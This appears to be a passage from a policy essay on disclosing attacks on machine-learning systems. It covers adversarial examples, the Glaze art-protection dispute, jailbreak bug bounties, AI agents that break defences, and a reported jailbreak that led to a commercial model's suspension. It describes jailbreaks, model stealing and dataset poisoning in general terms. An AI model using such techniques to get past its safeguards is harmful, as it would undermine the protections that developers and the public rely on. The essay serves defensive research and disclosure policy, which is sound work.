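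*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for weighing these effects. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that OpenAI and its critics both borrowed their arguments from computer security. Publication often helps defenders there because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

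In some other fields, publishing an attack helps defenders less because the weakness is harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Defenders also gain little from research on how to make a virus if nobody can develop a vaccine against it.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Experts who nearly had an insight themselves benefit most from reading it, while finished code is most useful to people who could not have written it. They also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

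They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can fix the habit of recognising people by their voices.

This reason applies less to attacks on models, because if someone publishes a jailbreak, the company that hosts the model can update the model for every user at once. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is superficial or built into the system, and on that question adversarial attacks look worse than ordinary software bugs. A company may be able to block a particular jailbreak, but nobody has found a general fix even for attacks that make small changes to images. And if the model's parameters are public, the company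 can't force people to stop using the old version.

### Whether attackers need the research

There is little evidence that criminals use the attacks common in the academic literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades.

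They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues explain such results by arguing that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. If so, publishing a gradient attack helps criminals only when it makes that attack take fewer resources than the simple tricks.

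Incident databases contain only what people noticed and reported, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detection systems, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support. Some supposed counterexamples are also weak. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real-world cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice.

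It is doubtful that publishing gradient attacks on classifiers gives attackers something they can use. Publishing a jailbreak that works as written more plausibly does, because anyone who can copy text can use it.

It is harder to test whether attackers would soon have found an attack themselves. Carlini gives one suggestive case, in which he and his co-authors stole part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars through the interface that OpenAI sells to customers. He argues that somebody was bound to rediscover the method because it follows from simple facts about linear algebra and language models. A week after they published, someone else published the same method, having found it independently. This shows that experts can rediscover an attack quickly, but not that criminals would have. Shevlane and Dafoe would also not accept a rival's publication as an excuse for publishing an attack.

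### Waiting for a patch

Carlini says that the harder a flaw is to patch, the sooner researchers should publish it. A website's owner can fix a bug for everyone in one step, so it makes sense to give the owner time first. But if someone found a way to break AES, a standard encryption method, switching to a new cipher would not protect the AES-encrypted files that others had already downloaded. Carlini argues that waiting to publish would only lead more people to rely on a broken system.

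Carlini's rule seems to conflict with Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, in which the lack of a good fix counts against publication. Master-key locks, for example, are hard to fix, so the rule favours publishing early, while the framework suggests that publication mainly helps burglars.

One of Carlini's own cases suggests a way to reconcile them. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled. The flaw could in principle be patched, but the people who built the system had left, and he expected a fix to take a long time. He kept quiet for four years, partly because students had to use the system, so a public warning would not have protected them.

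What matters, then, is both whether the owner can fix the flaw and whether people who hear about it can avoid further harm.

| Flaw | Can the owner fix it? | Can users protect themselves once they know? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in an ordinary website | Quickly | Sometimes | Wait for the fix |
| Berkeley's enrolment system | Slowly | No | Wait |
| Broken encryption | Not for files already copied | Yes, for new files | Publish early |
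| Master-key locks | Only by replacing them | Building owners can, at a cost; tenants mostly cannot | Unclear |

The rule also assumes that attackers already have the method or will have it soon. Carlini writes that with an unpatchable flaw, basically all the damage has already happened. The data is already exposed, but a copied encrypted file does no harm until someone can decrypt it. If nobody else would find the attack for ten years, publishing it today brings that harm forward by ten years. Early publication is therefore easiest to defend when the assumption about attackers is probably true.

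### The dispute over Glaze

Carlini set out his rule in June 2024, during a dispute over Glaze, a free tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago. Forgers can train an image model on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Before the artist posts a picture, Glaze makes small changes to it that people barely notice but that cause a model to learn a different style. This reverses the usual roles, because the artist adds the adversarial perturbation and the attacker tries to remove it.

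In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini et al. tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on work by ten artists. For each artist, they trained one model on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, and asked people which model's output was better or closer to the artist's style. People should choose the model trained on protected pictures half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

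When Hönig and colleagues used a standard training script and did not try to get round Glaze, people chose the model trained on protected pictures 30% of the time. They then added random noise to the protected pictures and cleaned them up with an existing tool for enlarging images, which raised the median across artists to 40%. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the protection tools' limits.

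In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had dismissed an earlier attack, IMPRESS, partly on the grounds that it had little effect for artists who were not already famous. The noise method did not have this weakness, with success rates of 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the tools about their attack before publishing it. The Glaze team thanked them and released version 2.1, which resists the attack better. But the team pointed out that the attack removes detail from the picture along with the protection, especially in faces and textured art.

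They disagreed mainly about imperfect protection. The team took the paper to mean that such protection is worse than none, and replied that virus scanners and spam filters are valuable even though attackers sometimes get past them. Artists suffer harm every day, legal remedies take years, and artists can apply an updated version of Glaze to their work. The team had never promised permanent protection, and the Glaze website warns that a future method could expose pictures the tool had protected.

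Carlini replied that Glaze, like a broken cipher, cannot be patched. A forger can download protected pictures today, wait for someone to publish an attack, and then train a model on them. An artist who posts a new version cannot recall the old copies. Carlini and his co-authors gave Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but he saw no reason to wait for a patch, because with each day of delay more artists might post work believing it was safe.

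He is right that virus scanners are a poor comparison in this respect. Updating a scanner protects the same computer from the next attack, but version 2.1 does nothing for pictures that forgers already have. The Glaze team's argument is stronger for artists who would post their work anyway, perhaps because they need customers to see it. A tool that makes forgery harder for a while helps them, though it slightly alters their pictures. Artists who would otherwise have kept their work offline may be worse off with a weak tool. Neither side presents evidence on how many artists are in each group.

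The dual-use objection is also weak here because Hönig and colleagues used only techniques that existed before the protections did, so forgers already had what they needed. Forgers could still learn from the paper that these techniques worked, since earlier tests had found similar ones ineffective, but it seems unlikely that this would have stayed secret.

Later attacks support that view. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, which learns from public examples how protection tools alter pictures and then removes the alterations. It recognised pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool from the same Chicago group, with 99.98% accuracy. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that a special attack is no longer necessary. They asked ordinary image models to remove noise from protected pictures.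 This defeated all six protection schemes they tested and worked better than four purpose-built attacks, including LightShed. More capable image models generally did better, so ordinary progress in image generation would have weakened these protections even if nobody had published an attack.

### What the need for proofs justifies

If attacks help people build provably robust models, that is a reason to publish some details of the attacks, but not necessarily all. People who want to certify a classifier against stickers need to know that an attacker may change everything inside a region of a certain size, but they don't need a sticker that fools a particular company's cameras. Jia and colleagues used an existing attack's list of word substitutions for their proofs without needing a message that gets past a working spam filter. Designers of agents had to learn that text from a web page can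 act as a command, and one harmless demonstration is enough to show that.

Training certifiable models sometimes requires a working attack as well as a description of one. Salman and colleagues needed a working attack, but they ran it on their own networks. The same is true of the attacks that test verifiers. The need for proofs therefore justifies publishing general-purpose code and a description of the kind of attack and its limits. It is a much weaker reason to publish working code against a product in use, particularly before the company has had a chance to fix it.

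The arguments for releasing everything are that others can reproduce the results and test defences. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed released their code, and argue that open code lets others find and correct mistakes. During the Glaze dispute, the Glaze team first tested the noise attack with its own version of the method, which produced worse pictures than it should have. Hönig and colleagues then shared their code, which produced better pictures, and the team updated its published results. Defenders who had only the written description would have underestimated the attack.

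Private sharing was enough in that case, but it doesn't help strangers who design a defence years later. Pleimling and colleagues could compare their method with earlier attacks partly because they chose attacks with public code. This is a strong argument for releasing code that breaks research defences, which usually have no users to harm. If the code attacks a product, researchers can get much of the same benefit by sharing it with the company first and publishing it after the fix.

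Defenders' secrecy also has drawbacks. The Glaze team does not publish its code, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Hönig and colleagues therefore had to test Glaze without seeing its code, and they still bypassed its protection. Artists cannot check how well the tool protects their own style.

### Certificates that help attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe note that defensive knowledge can sometimes improve attacks, for example when an attacker uses a detector to learn how to avoid detection. Robustness certificates can also help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used them to find smaller adversarial changes.

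The small network with margin 1 − |x| shows how this can work. Suppose an attacker starts at x = 0, where the network outputs A, and receives a certificate with a radius of 0.5. No point closer than that can be an adversarial example, so the attacker can skip them all. Suppose the attacker then jumps too far, to x = 3, where the network outputs B. If the certificate there has a radius of 1.9, the network outputs B at every point from 1.1 to 4.9. The attacker can therefore move straight back to 1.1, reducing the change from 3 to 1.1, and still have an adversarial example.

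Cullen and colleagues report that their attack produced adversarial examples of minimal size 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. As with the Shadow Attack, the certificates remain true. The attack can also help defenders, since it shows how close a certified radius comes to the smallest change that fools the model.

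Cullen and colleagues conclude that releasing certificates can reduce security. This gives a company a reason not to send every user the certified radius with the answer, but little reason to keep the method secret, because attackers who have the model can usually compute the certificates on their own. A company can also publish certified accuracy on a test set without revealing the radius for any new input.

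### Attacks written by AI agents

Until recently, breaking a new defence took an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do it alone. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences, with deliberately readable code, from a Google course that teaches people to attack models. For each of the 75 defences, an AI agent received a description and the code, and had to produce images that fooled the defended model.

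| Agent | Defences in real research code | Defences written as exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Best on research code, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025. Success on an exercise was a poor guide to success on real code. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in their test does not prove the original defence is broken, because they may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

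These scores are out of date because AI models have since improved a great deal. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that one automated tool for breaking into computer networks became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models that appeared around November 2025. Breaking into networks is a different task, but it also requires an agent to plan an attack, try it and learn from the failures. Agents can now do more than apply known methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents recombined published attacks on language models into new ones that mostly drew on existing methods but beat them, and that the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks.

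This weakens the premise that attackers would not soon have found a published attack themselves. An attacker who can set agents to work for a few days no longer has to wait for a researcher's paper. The premise still partly holds because published attacks remain among the agents' most useful materials. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues found that giving their agents an existing paper on how to break a defence made no significant difference. If agents now make much better use of such papers, publication helps attackers more than it did then.

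Automation also makes it less useful to withhold the code when publishing an idea. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that other people often build the missing tools, and an agent may now be able to do so within hours. People who could never have applied an academic attack themselves can ask an agent to do it, so a paper can help more attackers.

Defenders can use the same agents to test a model before they release it. Happe and colleagues still expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, because agents have made attacks cheaper and reduced the skill they require. They are writing about break-ins to computer systems, where criminals have so far used language models mainly to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. Attacks on models could follow the same pattern, but a defender who finds a weakness in a model often has no reliable way to remove it. Keeping an attack secret probably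 delays attackers less than it used to, so it makes most sense when somebody is using the delay to fix the flaw.

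## How attacks are disclosed in practice

Researchers who find software flaws have long delayed publication to allow time for a fix. Machine-learning researchers began doing the same when their attacks started to affect products, though their papers seldom mention it. AI companies also ask for such delays, but often on terms that many security researchers reject.

### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

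Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes a flaw at once, so that users know about it and the vendor (the company behind the software) has to act. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and allows an agreed time for a fix before publishing. According to Happe and colleagues, practitioners defended full disclosure as essential for making defenders aware of flaws, while vendors and computer emergency response teams preferred coordinated disclosure.

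Full disclosure is risky because attackers often move faster than defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. But a vendor that can postpone publication indefinitely has little reason to fix the flaw quickly, so coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline.

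One flaw can affect products from many vendors, and a researcher may not know whom to contact. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes with the affected vendors under an embargo, and publishes an advisory afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no single vendor can then suppress the finding indefinitely.

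Governments have also tried to control attack tools. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to their list of controlled dual-use goods. Researchers and major vendors objected that this would hinder routine work, such as sharing details of a flaw across borders. Happe and colleagues report that the United States declined to implement the rule as written and that a narrower version followed.

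### When machine-learning researchers began to wait

Machine learning had no disclosure norms when Carlini began attacking models in 2018. Carlini says he and his co-authors considered giving advance notice but saw little benefit because "no one was really using machine learning models". They told the designers of each defence, checked their own papers for errors and published without delay. Companies did use machine learning in 2018, but the reasoning holds for research defences that had no users.

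Later attacks targeted systems that people were using. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Carlini and his co-authors could buy expired domains for under a hundred dollars and put their own pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloaded the dataset to train a model would have trained it on those pictures. The researchers told the datasets' maintainers and advised them to add integrity checks, which detect whether a file has changed since it was listed. The maintainers added the checks before the attack became public. The researchers also warned Wikipedia about a related weakness.

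Researchers stole part of a ChatGPT model by exploiting the design of one of OpenAI's customer interfaces. Because OpenAI could change that interface, the researchers told the company about the attack, and it released a fix before they published. Lent and colleagues praise the paper for plainly reporting the disclosure and the fix.

The same team waited longest before publishing an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce some of its training data. Carlini normally publishes such attacks as soon as he finds them, because during any delay somebody else might train a model on sensitive data and release it. But he gave OpenAI 90 days, again because the company could change the interface.

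This fits Carlini's rule that flaws that are easy to patch justify delaying publication longer. But each fix stopped only one attack. Checks on a few datasets leave other datasets open to poisoning, so he wanted to publish even after the maintainers had acted. For his first research paper, on browser extensions, he and a colleague had also reported the individual flaws, waited for fixes, and then published so that other developers would not repeat the mistakes.

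### What papers report

Carlini's cases show how one experienced attacker works, but surveys suggest that few papers report anything similar. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models. They found that 41 did not discuss ethics and that none reported coordinating disclosure with anyone.

The second result is less alarming than it sounds. Many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public models such as BERT, for which it is often unclear who would make a fix. The survey would also miss a private email to a company if the paper did not mention it. But papers on newer commercial models did not report any coordination either.

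Lent and colleagues describe several obstacles to coordinating with developers. A developer usually can't repair a model by changing a few lines of code, and retraining may cost too much. A public model may no longer have a maintainer. Researchers who test an attack on dozens of models would have to contact dozens of developers. Where coordination is possible, they recommend giving developers 60 to 90 days' notice and recording this in the paper. They also encourage publishing code when appropriate, because defenders have less time than criminals to rebuild an attack from a description. About 36% of the papers came without usable code.

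Research on AI agents that break into computer systems shows a similar gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that present such agents. Thirty-one recognised that attackers could misuse the work, but only 8 of the 54 reported a specific countermeasure. The countermeasures counted were telling the company concerned about a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Seven of the 8 papers were among the 31, so 24 recognised the danger but reported no specific countermeasure. If general security advice is included, the number rises from 8 to 17.

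The count is strict in some respects. Of the 54 papers, 23 did not mention releasing the agent, and the researchers may have kept some of those agents private for safety without saying so. Most papers also used known techniques and had no new flaw to report, and the only one that found a new flaw reported it. But in nine papers, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards to get its help with the attack, and none of the nine papers mentioned telling the model's provider. By contrast, 49 of the 54 papers described precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment.

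Researchers can also publish an attack in part. Four of the 54 papers withheld their code for security reasons or gave it only to approved people. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three commercial models in conversations of up to ten rounds. It withheld the attack prompts and two of the five harmful goals, but released the evaluation code and the scores. How much this protects depends on what else is public. Its list of released tools includes a language model trained to write attack prompts, and anyone who can run that model could generate new ones.

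Security conferences have begun to set stricter ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six leading conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require every paper to have an ethics section. Only 20 of the 54 papers had one. USENIX also asks researchers to weigh harms and benefits for everyone affected and to list any risks they have not reduced. Four of the six call for coordinated disclosure in at least some circumstances.

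Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. That seems right for rules that require a general ethics section. Rules on coordinated disclosure require more, because researchers have to contact somebody to comply honestly.

### Bounties and confidentiality

Software companies commonly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, but Anthropic was about to test one. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had bounties concerning biological weapons. These were for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests.

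OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) describes an ongoing private programme. The company doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026. In the version that opened in April, the winning prompt had to get answers to five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which it judges by an internal rubric. Both companies choose who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement.

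| Channel | What it covers | Reward | Can researchers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* | Universal jailbreaks, biology | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* and its successor | Universal jailbreaks, biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | No, findings are confidential |
| Anthropic's software bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure, not jailbreaks | Varies | Yes, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
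| Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for hacking | None | Yes, at an agreed time |

Companies have good reasons to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. Anthropic has argued that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to disclose jailbreaks might sell them to criminals.

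Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to how much the agreements cover and how long they last. They agree that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay confidential. But they want researchers to be free to describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed, and to tell governments and other affected companies. Telling other companies answers the argument about their models, because they can't fix a jailbreak that nobody is allowed to tell them about. Permanent secrecy also keeps the finding from people who design defences elsewhere, including those deciding which inputs a proof should cover.

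Anthropic accepts much of this for ordinary software. Its software bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning biological weapons. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their claim overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting such jailbreaks and whose software bounty policy gives an email address for others.

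Even when a company has an address for reports, researchers may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence, but they offer no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

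Google pays for reports of security flaws in its AI products but not for jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced its AI bounty programme that October in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems because Google did not think rewards were the right format for problems with a model's content. Google wants people to report these problems through its products instead, and has argued that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

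Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback tools, they could mark a response as unsafe but couldn't explain the technique, and they received no acknowledgement. Google's reasoning partly supports not paying for each jailbreak, since research involving one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. But a company could accept detailed reports without paying for them.

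### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak apparently led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

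The claim that a jailbreak prompted the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

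Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over findings this narrow, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic made this fix in less than three weeks, which supports giving companies notice before publishing a particular jailbreak. The fix does not remove the general weakness, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully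 resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic then opened its cyber-jailbreak programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. They attribute the difference from the biology bounty to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports this explanation, but the risks also differ in kind, because a vendor can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak helps someone find, while no similar patch can protect people from a biological weapon.

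### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and companies and governments had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors score four things:

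- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

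Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating than it would today. The same jailbreak would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score at or near zero for capability gain.

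Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm it adds. But one company's weak safeguards can then lower the rating of jailbreaks in other companies' models, since attackers could use the weakly protected model instead. A government that wants to know how well a company protects its own model would need another measure.

The discoverability score also depends on disclosure. A technique can score zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the highest score once it is public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. This increase is reasonable while the jailbreak still works, but it is not a reason to keep the jailbreak secret after a fix.

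### Reporting to someone other than the company

Companies that grade reports about their own models have a conflict of interest, even if they use a common scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports throughout the year, grade them by a shared standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, researchers could publish their work and receive credit and a company-funded reward. The clearing house would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks and how long companies take to fix them.

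Part of this already exists. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that forwards reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which can then coordinate the response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on companies choosing to take part. Some companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use this agreement.

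A clearing house for jailbreaks would face problems that are less severe with ordinary software flaws. A company may block one wording while a close variant still works, so it can be hard to tell when the embargo should end. A fixed deadline removes that uncertainty but may make public a technique that still works. Criminals would also want to steal the clearing house's collection of jailbreaks. These are reasons to limit what it stores and publishes, but they don't justify letting each company decide alone whether to tell anyone else about a flaw.

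Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a model for harmful output usually breaks the company's terms of use. In its software bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its guidelines. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them. US Justice Department guidelines from 2022 discourage prosecuting good-faith security research, but Lent and colleagues note that this exemption is not written into law. Guidelines for prosecutors also don't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

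Companies could solve much of this by explicitly extending their safe harbour promise to good-faith jailbreak research and agreeing not to close researchers' accounts for it. They would still need to distinguish researchers from attackers, since both may send the same prompts. Anthropic already requires people in its software bounty to test from accounts registered with a special email address, and a similar arrangement could work for jailbreaks.
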